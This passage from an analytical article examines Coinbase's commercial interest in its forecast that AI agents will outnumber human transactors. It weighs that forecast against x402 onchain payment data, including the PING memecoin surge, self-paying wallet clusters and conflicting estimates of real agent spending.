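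Armstrong gave a better answer later in the same call, when another analyst asked about competing blockchains. Armstrong argued that people who send money between platforms prefer to stay in one stablecoin because converting costs money. The same is true of software, so even an agent with no loyalty will use USDC if most sellers want it. However, this protects USDC better than it protects Base, since USDC also runs on other blockchains. If agents moved to one of those, Coinbase would lose the tiny Base fees but keep its share of the interest.

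Coinbase has also prepared for the possibility that USDC loses market share. It joined the consortium behind OpenUSD, a rival stablecoin that had not launched by July. Armstrong said Coinbase wants to support every major stablecoin and make a deal on each where it can. But he called the terms on USDC "arguably the strongest", so a switch to another stablecoin would probably cost Coinbase money.

### Armstrong's commercial interest

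Coinbase needs new sources of income. Its third-quarter revenue fell 35% from a year earlier, and transaction revenue fell 44%, as crypto prices moved less than they had in years and customers traded less. Coinbase reported a profit of $719 million, but according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026), almost all of its reported earnings per share came from $715 million in gains on its own crypto holdings. Adjusted net income was $77.7 million.

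In May, Coinbase cut about 700 jobs, or 14% of its staff. It told the SEC that it wanted to manage costs under current market conditions and "optimize" its operations. Haas said the company had protected spending on growing products, such as derivatives and prediction markets.

A forecast of billions of new customers is useful to a company in that position. On the May call, Haas described "agents outnumbering humans" as "another catalyst for growth for us". The forecast also helps recruit developers, who are more likely to add x402 to a service if they expect agents to pay for it. If enough developers believe the forecast, they will build some of the market that Armstrong predicts. Coinbase can also help build that market by paying network fees for its users.

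Coinbase's commercial interest doesn't make the forecast false, and Armstrong may have built these products because he believed it. He was already making the argument in 2023, so the slump can't explain where the idea came from. But Coinbase had a commercial interest then too, since it had launched Base and was earning money from USDC before the Decrypt interview that December.

Coinbase's financial interest is a reason to be more suspicious of some of Armstrong's claims than others. Many people with nothing to sell in crypto also expect agents to become numerous. Coinbase gains little from that alone, because it earns nothing when an agent pays with its owner's Visa card. It gains if agents use stablecoins, more if they use USDC, and a little more if they do so on Base. Armstrong's confidence is weakest as evidence for these parts of the forecast, which need support from people who don't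 share in the income.

By the same reasoning, the modest statements on the July calls are quite credible. Armstrong and Haas had a strong incentive to show investors that agents were bringing in money, but both said it was too early. Coinbase readily promotes a new business once it has revenue to report. In May, Haas said prediction markets were earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million after only their second month of meaningful operation. In July, more than a year after x402 came out, Coinbase had no such figure for agents.

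## How much agents have paid, late 2025 to late 2026

Coinbase had no revenue figure for agents, but anyone can count x402 payments onchain. Base had processed about 138.5 million of them by the end of September 2026, though most appear to have been transfers between linked wallets. Purchases apparently made by AI agents have totaled between about $154,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025, including payments on two other blockchains.

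### The PING surge and the wallets that paid themselves

x402 handled 46,574 transactions in September 2025, according to ForkLog's *Transaction Volume of Coinbase’s x402 Protocol Surges by 10,000%*. In the week of 20 to 26 October, it handled 932,440, worth $913,888. Armstrong posted that x402 was "growing like crazy", according to crypto.news' *Coinbase x402 protocol logs 500000 transactions*.

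Much of that growth came from PING, a memecoin (a token that people buy mainly to speculate on). Anyone who sent a payment through x402 received newly created PING tokens. The average payment that week was 98 cents, which is high for an API call but plausible for a speculative purchase. The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis later found that PING had temporarily raised weekly transactions by more than 10,000%, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). Alongside Armstrong's post, crypto.news reported a rise of 10,780%, so the growth he was celebrating was probably due to PING.

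PING does not explain the much larger numbers that followed. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* dates the sharpest jump in the record to 13 November, when three wallets began sending payments to their own addresses. They made 27.1 million of these payments, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. In December, most of the traffic came from two operators, lnpay and t54.

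The study's monthly figures for Base look little like those of a growing customer base. The payment totals for October and January are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

| Month | x402 payments | Paying addresses | Payments per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4.0 million | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64.3 million | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43.0 million | 46,791 | 920 |
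| January 2026 | 12.1 million | 14,581 | 832 |

Payments rose sixteenfold between October and November, while the number of payers fell by a third. By January, more than 90% of October's payers had stopped making payments.

### The collapse and recovery in 2026

Artemis Analytics, a crypto data company, counted an average of 731,000 x402 transactions a day in December and about 57,000 a day in February. *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026) quoted an Artemis analyst who thought the new tools showed where things were heading, "but the demand really isn't here yet".

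A new fee probably caused part of the fall. Coinbase's facilitator had submitted most x402 payments on Base for free, but on 1 January it began charging for each one. According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, the largest sustained drop in the record began that day. Some large operators also shut down their wallets later in January, and the study can't separate the two effects. Still, the fee was small enough that buyers who needed the data would usually have paid it, but it gave anyone making payments only to raise the count a strong reason to stop.

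Traffic then recovered from 159,600 transactions on 13 March to 672,800 on 10 June, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* (2026). The article pointed to the travel company Travala's early June launch of a tool that lets agents book hotels. But on 9 June a single wallet started paying a single recipient, adding about 395,000 payments a day by the study's estimate. The two sources count differently, but a jump of that size would be about three quarters of the three-month rise.

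Chainalysis reported in June that x402 had passed 100 million transactions on Base. Roy, in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, called this one of the clearest signs yet that payments between machines were gaining traction. In October, Chainalysis put the total at about 138.5 million by the end of the third quarter (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). These totals are cumulative, so they kept rising even while daily traffic fell by more than 90%. In the Hong Kong-led study's own count, which runs to late June, 81% of the payments on Base took place before the end of December 2025.

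Chainalysis also looked at how wallets behave, which is more informative. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón took this as a sign that developers are funding ongoing tasks instead of one-off experiments.

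That may be right, but repeat use does little to distinguish customers from wallets that an operator sets up to pay itself, which also spend quickly and come back often. One operator funded its payers and had the money back 16 seconds later. Only about 2% of the wallets in operators' clusters were active on just one day, compared with 6% of those that paid advertised services.

### Why the published totals disagree

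In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, a figure taken from x402's own website. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as 5 February to 7 March. For the same 30 days, Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, found only about $3 million in onchain data from the company Allium. Lucas Shin of Artemis then filtered out wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, leaving $1.6 million. Levine is an investment partner at the venture firm a16z crypto, which gave him little reason to make the market look small.

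Self-dealing explains the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million, but not why the website's figure was eight times Allium's. The website was probably showing an old number. In late August, Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions* (2026) quoted the website's totals for "the past 30 days" as 75.41 million transactions and $24.24 million. Bloomberg had reported the same $24 million more than five months earlier, and a live 30-day total would have changed by then. The transaction total works out to 2.5 million a day, but Artemis counted only 57,000 a day in February. Traffic was that heavy only around November 2025, when the three wallets were paying themselves.

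Unfiltered totals since the launch agree much better, at about $50 million moved through x402. Coinbase reported a total of $50 million across 165 million transactions in April, and the tracker x402scan had reached $52.1 million by 11 July, according to Merit Systems' *What is x402*. There is a lot of dispute about how much of that money to exclude. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses Artemis data up to 21 April and leaves out known wash trades and tests, gives only $15.0 million.

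Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) used a broader definition and found a far larger total, $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August. It counted every USDC transfer that used the same kind of signed authorization as x402. Of the total, 88% went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

### Base's share of the payments

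Coinbase has said over 90% of agent payment volume is on Base. For x402, this was about right in October 2025, when Dune, an analytics platform, put more than 98% of activity on Base and similar Ethereum-type networks, with Base well ahead. It was less accurate by June 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that Base had 83% of the combined x402 value on Base and Solana, a competing blockchain.

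By mid-August, Solana had about 70% of monthly x402 volume, according to Solana Compass, an outlet devoted to that blockchain. A developer it cited attributed Solana's lead in daily transactions mostly to one company, BlockRun, which had started routing its agents' payments there. If one company can determine which network leads, neither network has a broad base of buyers yet. Coinbase may define agent payments differently, but on these figures its claim no longer held for x402 by late summer.

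### Payments that stay within one group of wallets

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, published in July 2026, is the most thorough attempt to distinguish trade from self-dealing. It covers 136.7 million settlements, worth $44.1 million, that known facilitators submitted on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The researchers checked whether the money ever left the payer's own group of wallets.

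They put wallets in the same cluster if one source had funded them all and funded almost nothing else, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Exchanges didn't count as a shared source, since they fund wallets for huge numbers of unrelated customers. The researchers then sorted every payment by where it went:

| Type of payment | Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
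|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Back to the same wallet, or around a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | To another wallet in the payer's cluster, which some money does leave | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | Outside any cluster the payer belongs to | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The lnpay cluster is an example of internal payments. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address and none to any outside seller. The address received $415,765, and 98% of it went back to the funder.

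An operator like this might still have real customers. A company that manages its customers' wallets could record their purchases in this way, with the money circulating inside its own cluster. The study therefore describes only the fictitious payments as manufactured. It also finds that 72% of all payments would still be fictitious or internal even if every internal cluster identified only by a shared funder, the weaker evidence, turned out to be innocent.

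Independent trade comes to at most $20.3 million, the total of all payments the study could not show to be fictitious. A narrower count, $187,861, includes only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog from payers with no detectable link to them. The two figures differ so much because many recipients are not in the catalog and could be private services or ordinary wallets. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some payers and sellers may have links that the study didn't detect.

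The number of payments is particularly weak evidence of real demand because it is so cheap to inflate. The study estimates that network fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and a second estimate, from a larger sample, is only $142,996. Facilitators paid those fees, so the operators paid less. The lnpay cluster's 31.6 million payments cost its funder $6,917, or about $220 per million. At that price, somebody might well send x402 payments just to make a service look popular, especially since public trackers rank services by the number of payments they receive.

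### How much of it came from AI agents

Even a payment between strangers may come from an ordinary script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate how much came from agents, starting with $52.7 million in x402 payments made since May 2025 on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. After Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

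Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The looser test required a payer's payments to average less than a dollar and vary in size. Payers that passed it accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required a payer to continue this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. Payers that passed it accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000.

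Both tests can miss real agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same forecast from one weather service every hour pays a fixed price and looks like a script. The one-dollar limit probably matters more for the totals, because TFTC reports that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value Chainalysis found on Base. An agent that mostly books hotel rooms fails both tests, however capable it is. A script that buys from several sellers at varying prices, on the other hand, passes. The range is a reasonable guess about agents that make small purchases, but it is of very little use for estimating what agents that make large ones have paid.

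Bitquery found a similar concentration in more recent data. One wallet on Base paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second, with an average payment of about 0.7 cents. It paid 183,820 different prices, as a customer with metered billing might, so it may be a single real buyer. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million one-cent payments to a few dozen others. These two patterns made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery classed as coming from agents, leaving about 2.2 million a month.

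Some of the remaining payments are for real business. Firecrawl sells web scraping through x402 for a cent per query, and Levine describes sales teams whose agents pay a few cents at a time for information about potential customers. Levine bought the data for the article the same way, for 47 cents. The median seller on Base took in only $2.50 in August, by Bitquery's count, but about 1,300 sellers received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still selling in August. Those sellers are better evidence for Armstrong's forecast than the 138.5 million payments, because their sales suggest that somebody wants what they offer.

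### Agents compared with people

Armstrong predicted in March that more agents than humans would soon be making transactions. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found 491,587 paying addresses on Base and 227,133 on Solana, about 719,000 in total. x402scan's newer count, from July, was 840,400 buyers. Even if each address were a separate agent, the total would be less than a tenth of the 9.3 million monthly transacting users Coinbase had in late 2025.

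That comparison favors agents, because it counts every address that paid over many months but only the people who used Coinbase in a single month. Only 14,581 addresses made x402 payments on Base in January, or one for every 640 Coinbase users. Coinbase reported about 69,000 active agents in April. The Defiant reported 480,000 for the same month, but that is close to the study's count of every address that had ever paid on Base, so it probably includes many that had stopped. Counting addresses is also an imperfect way to count agents, because lnpay's operator had hundreds of addresses, while a company could pay for many agents from one wallet.

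Agents were also far behind in the number of payments. Bitquery's count of 2.2 million a month is about 71,000 a day, as many as a town of 35,000 people would make if each person made two a day. The count leaves out Solana, where Bitquery could only count transfers of a cent or less whose network fee someone else had paid. It found 869,392 of those in one day, including an unknown amount of spam. Adding all of them would bring the total to about 940,000 a day, as many as 470,000 people would make at the same rate.

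The gap is even wider in dollars. Hodge estimates that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026, about as much as one or two American households spend.

All of these figures cover x402 or payments that look like it. If an agent trades through its owner's Coinbase account, the trade appears in Coinbase's records but not in these counts. Agents' card payments leave no public record, and there is no comparable total for them. The rival Machine Payments Protocol was still tiny in the spring, with about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa.

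Heavy card use by agents would bring them closer to outnumbering people in making transactions, as Armstrong predicts, but it would count against his prediction that stablecoins will become their default payment method. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value was in USDC, but the x402 data can't settle the second prediction because nearly every seller in the catalog asks for USDC.
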